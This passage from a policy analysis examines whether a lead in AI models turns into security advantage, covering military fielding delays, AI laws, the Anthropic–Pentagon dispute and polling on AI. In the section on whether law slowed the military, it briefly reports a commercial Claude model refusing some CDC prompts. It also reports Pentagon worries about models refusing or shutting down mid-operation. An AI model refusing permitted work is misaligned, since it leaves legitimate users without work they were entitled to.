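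Physical systems are further behind. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of its latest competition (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Ukraine makes about four million a year. A new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite the services' scattered drone programmes, is due to begin operating by October 2027. It needs authorisation from Congress, though officials say Hegseth could delegate some existing powers without that authorisation (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

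### Two readings of recent wars

The American campaign against Iran, from 28 February to 8 April 2026, was probably the first war in which a military made significant use of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. American planners used AI to combine intelligence reports, rank targets and put together strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). They worked in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that shows intelligence from many sources on one screen.

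An American intelligence official said that planners had once processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision, an older kind of AI that recognises objects in images, raised the number to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 24 hours of the war, Maven helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets, and operations moved at more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

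Supporters of the first-mover claim could see this as confirmation. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) had predicted in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* that the first military to use AI agents well would have an "overwhelmingly decisive" advantage. They imagine agents for intelligence, logistics and planning that check one another's work all night and offer commanders new options within seconds. In their scenario, an enemy whose staff needed one to three days for each decision would always be reacting to a situation that had already changed. Two of the three, as they acknowledge, were executives at Scale AI, which sells such systems to the Pentagon.

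Paul Scharre of CNAS drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He argues that cheap drones and widely available AI are taking away the technological superiority on which American forces have relied for decades. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets, yet Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and killed seven American service members. The defenders sometimes fired a $4 million Patriot missile at a drone that cost $35,000 or less. When Scharre wrote in June, the regime was still in power and still controlled traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

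The strike figures partly support Scharre. The campaign struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 a day that Maven could reportedly process. So a shortage of processed targets probably did not limit the campaign, and a model twice as good would not have doubled the strikes. Aircraft, munitions and decisions about what was worth hitting may have mattered more. Daily averages can hide the value of speed, though, since finding a mobile launcher ten minutes sooner may allow forces to destroy it before it fires.

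Drones and AI models are also narrowing the gap between stronger and weaker militaries, but for different reasons, and the war is better evidence about drones. Iran did its damage with missiles and simple drones, not with AI models copied from American companies. CFR's *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* calls this "precise mass", the use of cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers. Scharre's case that AI will narrow the gap rests mostly on how closely Chinese models follow American ones, and on his expectation that within months China's armed forces would have models as good as those used in Iran.

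He also cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which the average gap between the two sides' military technology was under three years. If gaps of that size were normal, a seven-month lead would not be unusual, and how each side fought would often matter more. AI now changes more in seven months than tanks did in three years, so the comparison may understate the lead.

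Neither reading has been properly tested. Jensen and colleagues describe planning agents more capable than any the Pentagon was publicly known to be using in Iran. Iran also had no comparable AI, so the war showed that a large advantage in AI did not bring victory over a weaker state, but left open what a small advantage would do against China. Scharre thinks that in such a contest the side with more computing power could run its models more widely, even if both sides' models were equally good.

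### Hacking with a better model

Cyber operations avoid most of the barriers that Steckler describes. An intelligence service already has trained hackers, computers and a list of foreign networks it wants to enter. When it gets a better model, it can use it to search for flaws the same week. Defenders can also get results quickly, as Mozilla did with Mythos Preview. A slightly worse model is a poor substitute for a good one, as Kimi K3's failure on the browser flaws in July showed.

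AI companies responded by restricting who could use their strongest models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected technology companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own products. OpenAI offered its tools to thousands of verified security specialists. Scharre hopes that restricted release, which also makes distillation harder, could stretch a lead from three months to 18 months. In April Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected similar abilities to be available to everyone within 12 to 18 months. The British institute estimates that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber abilities, which implies a shorter wait.

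Defenders need that time because fixing a flaw takes longer than finding one. The software's maker has to write and test a patch, then every owner, including hospitals and power companies with old equipment, has to install it. Defending a network with AI agents also takes time. In August the Army was looking for agents that could watch its networks and block intruders automatically, but an official warned that hackers might attack the agents, as DefenseScoop reported in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). By October, Army Cyber Command had "mapped out" a protection team made up entirely of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

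#### Attack first or patch first?

A state that finds a flaw before its rival can keep it secret and use it, or have it fixed. Suppose the rival will find the same flaw in six months, and the state needs nine months to patch its own systems. If it starts patching now, its systems are exposed for

patching time − rival's delay = 9 − 6 = 3 months.

If a state keeps the flaw secret until its rival finds it, the state's systems are exposed for the full nine months. In return, it gets six months in which only its hackers can use the flaw.

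The calculation leaves out two things that favour attack. Hackers can often work out a flaw by comparing the patched software with the old version, so a patch endangers owners who are slow to install it. A spy who enters a network before the patch can also leave a hidden way back in that the patch doesn't close, so a short lead in models could give access that lasts for years.

But flaws that a state keeps secret can become public. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The WannaCry attack, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, then used the flaw to disable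 computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

Whether a state should patch a software flaw or exploit it depends largely on who uses the software. Americans rely heavily on the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else, so patching a flaw in those products early probably protects the United States more than exploiting it would help. If only the Chinese government uses the software, the United States has nothing of its own to patch. The leading state can therefore patch some flaws and exploit others. Defence may be less common than public evidence suggests, because companies announce the bugs they fix while intelligence services keep quiet about the networks they enter.

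### Breaking codes

Code-breaking could give the first mover an advantage that outlasts its lead in AI. Intelligence services can record encrypted messages that they can't yet read. If an AI model found a practical way to break the encryption, a service could read years of recorded messages at once, and the victim could not protect them by changing its encryption afterwards.

Replacing encryption is also slow because it is built into phones, bank cards, satellites and weapons, each of which may need new software or hardware. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target for moving its own systems to encryption that should resist quantum computers. If AI suddenly found a weakness, there would be much less time to prepare.

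In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

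The request suggests that the NSA took the findings seriously. It is unclear from the request whether the agency wanted time to fix American systems, a chance to read foreign messages, or both, because secrecy would help with either. The request also shows how much the government depends on its suppliers in this field. Private companies made the discoveries, and according to the public account, the NSA asked them to stop rather than ordering them to.

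Secrecy would protect the advantage only while nobody else found the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If Chinese models are seven months behind, a year-long American pause in research could let Chinese researchers find the weaknesses first. Pausing publication instead would carry less of this risk.

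### What remains of a seven-month lead

The American cases give rough values for the fielding delay, replacing the invented ones in earlier examples. The last column of the table shows the fielded lead, calculated with the formula, for a state whose models are seven months ahead.

| Task | Time it took | When the seven-month lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a new unmanned helicopter for operations | About 7 years | If the rival needs less than about 6 years and 5 months |
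| Adding ChatGPT to an unclassified portal | Almost 9 months | If the rival needs less than about 2 months |
| Replacing the model in about 90 per cent of classified work | About 6 months | Never; 1 month remains even if the rival has no delay |
| Using a new model to find software flaws | Up to 1 month | Never; at least 6 months remain |

One of these times is for a helicopter rather than an AI model, and the Pentagon may improve on all of them, so they give only a rough idea of scale. They still suggest that a lead in models turns into a security advantage most easily when trained people can use the new model with equipment they already have. This is true of hacking, code-breaking and some kinds of targeting. A seven-month lead matters little in a weapons programme that takes seven years, and a rival with better factories or faster procurement could field its weapon first even with a worse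 model.

An 18-month American lead, the most Scharre hopes for, would shrink to nine months after a delay as long as ChatGPT's. The Pentagon could cut that delay by about eight months by meeting its own 30-day target. Earlier work can also make later changes faster, as it did with Maven. Developers started building the platform in 2017, long before Claude existed, and because it was ready, planners could use a frontier model in a war soon after adding it. The size of the American lead in fielded AI depends just as much on the obstacles China's armed forces face.

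## What democratic law restrains, and by how much

Old computer networks, slow procurement and long tests account for most of the documented delays in giving American forces new AI. Law causes some of this delay, because Congress requires field tests of weapons, but that requirement is much older than modern AI. Newer laws could add delay when a company builds a model, when it sells the model, or when an armed force uses it. Most of the AI laws that democracies have passed apply when the model is sold.

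### Rules for building and selling models

Four laws in Europe and the United States deal directly with the most capable models.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Does a release need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for models since August 2025) | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Document the model, respect copyright, test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents | No, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards |
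| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
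| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |

The European act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it barely restricts building one. The American state laws mostly require paperwork. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks voluntarily before California's SB 53 required them. The law therefore probably changed their release dates very little, and no company seems to have blamed it for delaying a model in its first 11 months. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

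Audits could take more time than paperwork. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois was the first U.S. state to require annual audits. But these audits don't have to happen before each release, and the first ones are more than a year away.

The European act places heavier duties on companies that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and lending. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Such rules could slow the spread of AI through Europe's economy. If Ding is right about general-purpose technologies, a slower spread would matter more over a generation than who builds the best model. It would have little effect on who has the better hacking tools next year.

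Copyright law has been more of an expense than a delay for developers. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of about half a million books. A judge had ruled that training a model on books was legal but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could go on selling its models. A court order to retrain a model without disputed material would delay a developer more, possibly by months.

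### Late releases in Europe

The best evidence that law delays AI comes from products that Americans could use well before Europeans.

| Product | United States | European Union | Delay | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Almost 4 months | Privacy law (GDPR) |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | Privacy law (GDPR) |
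| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | About 5 months | Competition law (Digital Markets Act) |

These delays are long. Europeans waited longer for Meta's assistant than China has ever needed to match the best American model on Epoch AI's index. Privacy regulators also made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in 2023. None of these cases resulted from a law about AI safety. Ireland's data protection regulator asked Google how Bard would protect personal data and asked Meta to stop training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple blamed a law that requires it to open its devices to competitors, but it was fighting that law at the time and so had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

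The delays also did not shorten the American lead over China, because the American companies already had the technology and were selling it at home. European customers had less time to use it. Delays to consumer chatbots do not imply delays to military systems, since neither the privacy law nor the AI Act covers national security. The European cases show that law can hold back a product for a year or more, but not that it has held back a frontier model or an army.

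### Does removing rules buy speed?

Many opponents of AI regulation argue that a country should win the race first and deal with the dangers later. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. A burst of speed can produce a lasting lead.
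2. Rules cost enough time that removing them produces such a burst.
3. Being first adds more security than a hasty, lightly supervised release takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he cites Stanford figures in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Those figures come from chatbot users' votes, so they probably understate the American lead. His conclusion still holds, because a lead of a few months is not lasting, though it can help hackers.

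The second assumption matters most to the drag claim. Abiri's evidence against it comes largely from other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms try out new products under supervision. It cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent compared with the regulator's usual process.
- The median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade after a 2012 one.
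- A meta-analysis of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.
- IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 per cent.

The first two examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation. A 9.9-month wait would still be longer than the average American lead over China in models, which is seven months. If American developers had to wait that long for approval and Chinese developers did not, American developers would still finish models first, but Chinese developers would release them about three months earlier. The environmental studies measure innovation over years, and IBM was describing a standard for its own data, so neither is much evidence of how a legal duty affects the release date of a frontier model.

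Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a study by Janssen and colleagues of 4.1 million apps in Google's store, provides similar evidence about European privacy law. It found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half. Abiri answers the general complaint about European regulation by citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames the technology gap between Europe and America mainly on Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

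A law can ruin small app developers without being the reason Europe has no company like Google. Frontier AI companies are more like Google than like those developers. They have lawyers and billions of dollars, and most of their costs are for chips and electricity.

The text of the AI laws supports Abiri better than his analogies do. None of the four AI laws requires a developer to wait for approval, so repealing them would speed up development very little. This could change if a legislature required licenses, and the drug figures suggest how long a thorough review can take.

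### Nineteen days off the market

The Trump administration, while campaigning against regulation, caused the clearest interruption to American frontier models in 2026. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

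Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the administration's AI testing framework as licensing in practice. Companies might find it harder to plan for than a licensing statute, which would at least set out the tests and deadlines. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

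If the withdrawal had delayed every American user, including the armed forces, by nineteen days, it would have cut a seven-month lead by about a tenth, to a little under six and a half months. The real loss was probably smaller, because taking a model off the market doesn't necessarily stop its developer from using it in research, and it prevents Chinese developers from querying the model to distil it.

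Early access might even speed up fielding. Hegseth's target is to field a model within 30 days of its release, so a government that receives the model 30 days before release has twice as long to meet it, provided the people testing the model share it with the people who would use it.

The episode fits poorly with the claim that democracies are slow because of their laws, courts and voters. No legislature had ordered the withdrawal, no court had approved it beforehand, and an authoritarian government could have done it just as easily.

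### When the law forbids slowing down

Unlike most regulation, American antitrust law discourages companies from jointly holding back. It forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer customers. If several AI companies agreed to delay releasing better models, a court might find the agreement illegal even if their motive was safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on that theory, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, since each leader could have reached the same opinion alone. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep their colleagues out of safety discussions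 with rivals.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If a government ordered a slowdown by law, companies would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying a legal duty rather than making a private agreement.

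### Rules for weapons

The EU AI Act, the strictest of the AI laws, exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private firm runs them (Article 2(3)). If a civilian hospital later used an army's planning software, the act would apply to the hospital's use. A company that sells the same model to the public and to an army still has duties under the act for civilian uses, but these do not restrict what the army does.

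Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member countries to determine whether using a new weapon they develop or acquire would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each country conducts its own review, with no deadline and no duty to publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. China did join, so the treaty duty formally binds China, the follower in AI, but not the United States, the leader. AI could make these reviews more burdensome, because a weapon may behave differently after each update and lawyers may have to review it again.

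The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The version issued in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this double review, including:

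- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, such as a drone that steers itself through the last seconds of its flight
- supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case. The secretary could rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, although the Pentagon has to notify Congress of any change within 30 days. The Pentagon doesn't publish how long its reviews take, so outsiders can't easily measure the delay they cause.

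None of these three rules bans a military AI system that China or Russia fields. Many democracies did accept a ban of this kind on anti-personnel landmines, under a 1997 treaty that Russia never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they might need mines. Each left the treaty six months after giving notice. A democracy that banned a type of AI weapon and then changed its mind could face a similar delay, plus the time needed to build the weapon.

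Democratic law forbids some domestic uses of AI that China permits. The EU AI Act bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. These rules affect how a government controls its own population, and lifting them would probably not help it fight a foreign army.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

In 2026 an attempt to limit what the American armed forces could do with AI came from a private supplier, not from a law. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

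American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. The limits did not seem to worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

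The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to put a similar clause in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

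On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, even though the second implied that it was essential.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and told all military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

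Congress created the supply chain label to protect sensitive systems from sabotage and spying by an adversary. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, Hegseth applied the label under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

### Two courts, two answers

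In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said at the time that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had misused the statute.

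The Pentagon's case had rested on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to supply honest updates. Lin doubted that the government believed this. Michael had emailed Anthropic about a new contract the day after the Pentagon completed the designation, writing "we are very close here".

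Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. MeriTalk reported that the ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using the company's products. The temporary block had by then been in place for five months, and Lin noted that the government had not shown any harm from it.

In early September Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). He had some legal basis, because the label under the second statute was still in force. The federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the label, citing the "active military conflict". On 25 September the same court upheld it two to one.

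The appeals court majority thought it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after the company refused the two uses, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in important operations. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*,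 argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's words suggest Congress had different threats in mind.

### Did the law slow the military?

Law did very little to slow the Pentagon in this dispute. The restrictions were contract terms that the Pentagon had accepted and could decline to renew. No statute stopped it from using another company's model for the same purposes, and OpenAI was ready to sell one the same day. Neither court required the Pentagon to keep Claude, and Lin's orders evidently did not stop it from moving most of its classified work to other suppliers.

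The move still took months, but that was because the government chose to remove a product its staff were using. The Pentagon could have kept Claude for everything except the two refused uses and bought a second model for those. It might reasonably have disliked this arrangement. Michael said Anthropic told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to do that in the middle of a battle.

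Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar case for the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Lin's finding that Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely answers only part of this worry, since a model can also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. This happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

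The Pentagon tests each model before using it, which should catch many such refusals. Government lawyers replied that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware. That may be true, but it is equally true of models from OpenAI and Google. It is a better reason to keep several suppliers, or to keep AI out of tasks where a refusal would be disastrous, than to single out one company.

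The law gave Anthropic only partial protection for its refusal. Lin ruled that the government could not punish the company for criticising it, but she left open whether a company's choice about how customers may use its technology is itself protected speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). The appeals court then allowed the government to exclude a supplier partly because of such a choice. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained that the decision made things more uncertain for contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

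If the ruling stands, it could speed up fielding if suppliers that fear the label accept the Pentagon's terms sooner. It could also slow fielding if other suppliers decide that military work isn't worth the risk to their much larger civilian business. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. The United States has only three companies at the AI frontier, and losing one of them as a military supplier could delay the Pentagon more than any of the AI laws now in force.

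## Public opinion as a brake

The AI laws now in force slow American developers only slightly, but voters could demand stricter ones. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. That opinion becomes a constraint only if it changes what someone with power does. Voters can replace their legislators with ones who will pass stricter laws. A town council can block a data centre, and engineers can refuse to work on a project. A president can decide not to use a certain weapon because doing so would lose too much public support.

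Laws and refused permits would mostly slow the building of models, and so shorten a state's lead in developing them. Protests by engineers and reluctance to use a weapon would lengthen the delay before armed forces field the models.

People can believe AI is dangerous without acting on that belief. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of the whole sample, did not rank AI that highly. A politician who ignores their concern risks few votes as long as they vote on other issues.

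### What the pollsters asked

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64 per cent called it too fast and 8 per cent too slow. Democrats (76 per cent) were more likely than Republicans (54 per cent) to call it too fast. The result doesn't depend much on the wording. In February, Pew Research Center let people say they were unsure, and 63 per cent still chose "too quickly" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

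Questions about extinction are more sensitive to wording. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The widely quoted figure of 73 per cent combines 38 per cent who were very concerned and 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned. A person can be somewhat concerned about something unlikely, which helps to explain why Jain's figure is so much lower. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

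Ipsos (2026), in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, surveyed 32 countries and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports an earlier Ipsos poll in which 63 per cent of Americans agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Such questions are weak evidence about security policy, because someone who dislikes AI in shops and offices may still want the army to have it.

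Polls from China need extra caution. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that over 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50 and 70 per cent in a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. AI is a less dangerous subject than the party, but the government has made it a national goal, so some people may hesitate to criticise it to a stranger.

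### Safety or a lead over China

Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Gallup, Fox News and Napolitan News Service (2026) each asked Americans to weigh caution against speed, but they described the downside of caution differently.

| Pollster | Choice offered | Chose caution | Chose speed or lighter rules |
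|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Napolitan News Service | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let a country like China lead? | 43% | 33% |

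Respondents favored caution each time, but by a much smaller margin when the question linked strict rules to a Chinese lead. That effect isn't always so large. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 voters preferred stricter rules even if these might let China take the lead. In an earlier survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Politicians can therefore appeal to either the wish for safety or the wish to stay ahead.

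Many Americans also misjudge who is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of these missiles and that the United States was ahead.

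The AI gap has not yet had a similar effect on public opinion, and most Americans still want AI to slow down. Only 43 per cent told Pew that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. The figure was 26 per cent among adults under 30, less than half the share among people aged 65 and over.

### Opposition to autonomous weapons

Opinion about weapons seems to depend on what rivals are doing. The best-known evidence is Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Earlier surveys asked Americans whether they supported autonomous weapons without describing any situation. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most opposed them, including most military personnel, as she recalls in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016).

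Horowitz ran two experiments that gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information, so differences between the groups' answers should reflect the information rather than who was in each group. In the experiment on development, support rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons. In the experiment on use, people were much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops.

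Carpenter objected that the scenarios were biased in favour of the weapons. Horowitz denied this in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) and pointed to a weakness in the simpler surveys. A person who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so that person's answer may reveal nothing about autonomy. Both have a point. Horowitz's results show that opinion can change, but they don't predict what people would think after hearing both sides' arguments in a real crisis.

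Two later polls found much the same shift. Brookings asked about AI for warfare in 2018, and Gallup asked about autonomous weapons with AI in a survey that Axios covered in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

| Poll | Support | Oppose | Support if rivals are developing them | Oppose if rivals are developing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018 | 30% | 39% | 45% | 25% |
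| Gallup, 2025 | 39% | 48% | 53% | 32% |

In both polls, opponents initially led by nine points. When the question mentioned rivals, supporters led by 20 points in 2018 and 21 in 2025. These were ordinary polls with different wording, so the close match is partly luck, but seven years of news about AI do not seem to have weakened the effect.

A newer experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reported in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries. It made no significant difference to support whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This doesn't contradict Horowitz, who varied who else was developing the weapons, not whom they would attack. Chinese respondents were the most supportive, though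 some may have guessed which answer their government preferred.

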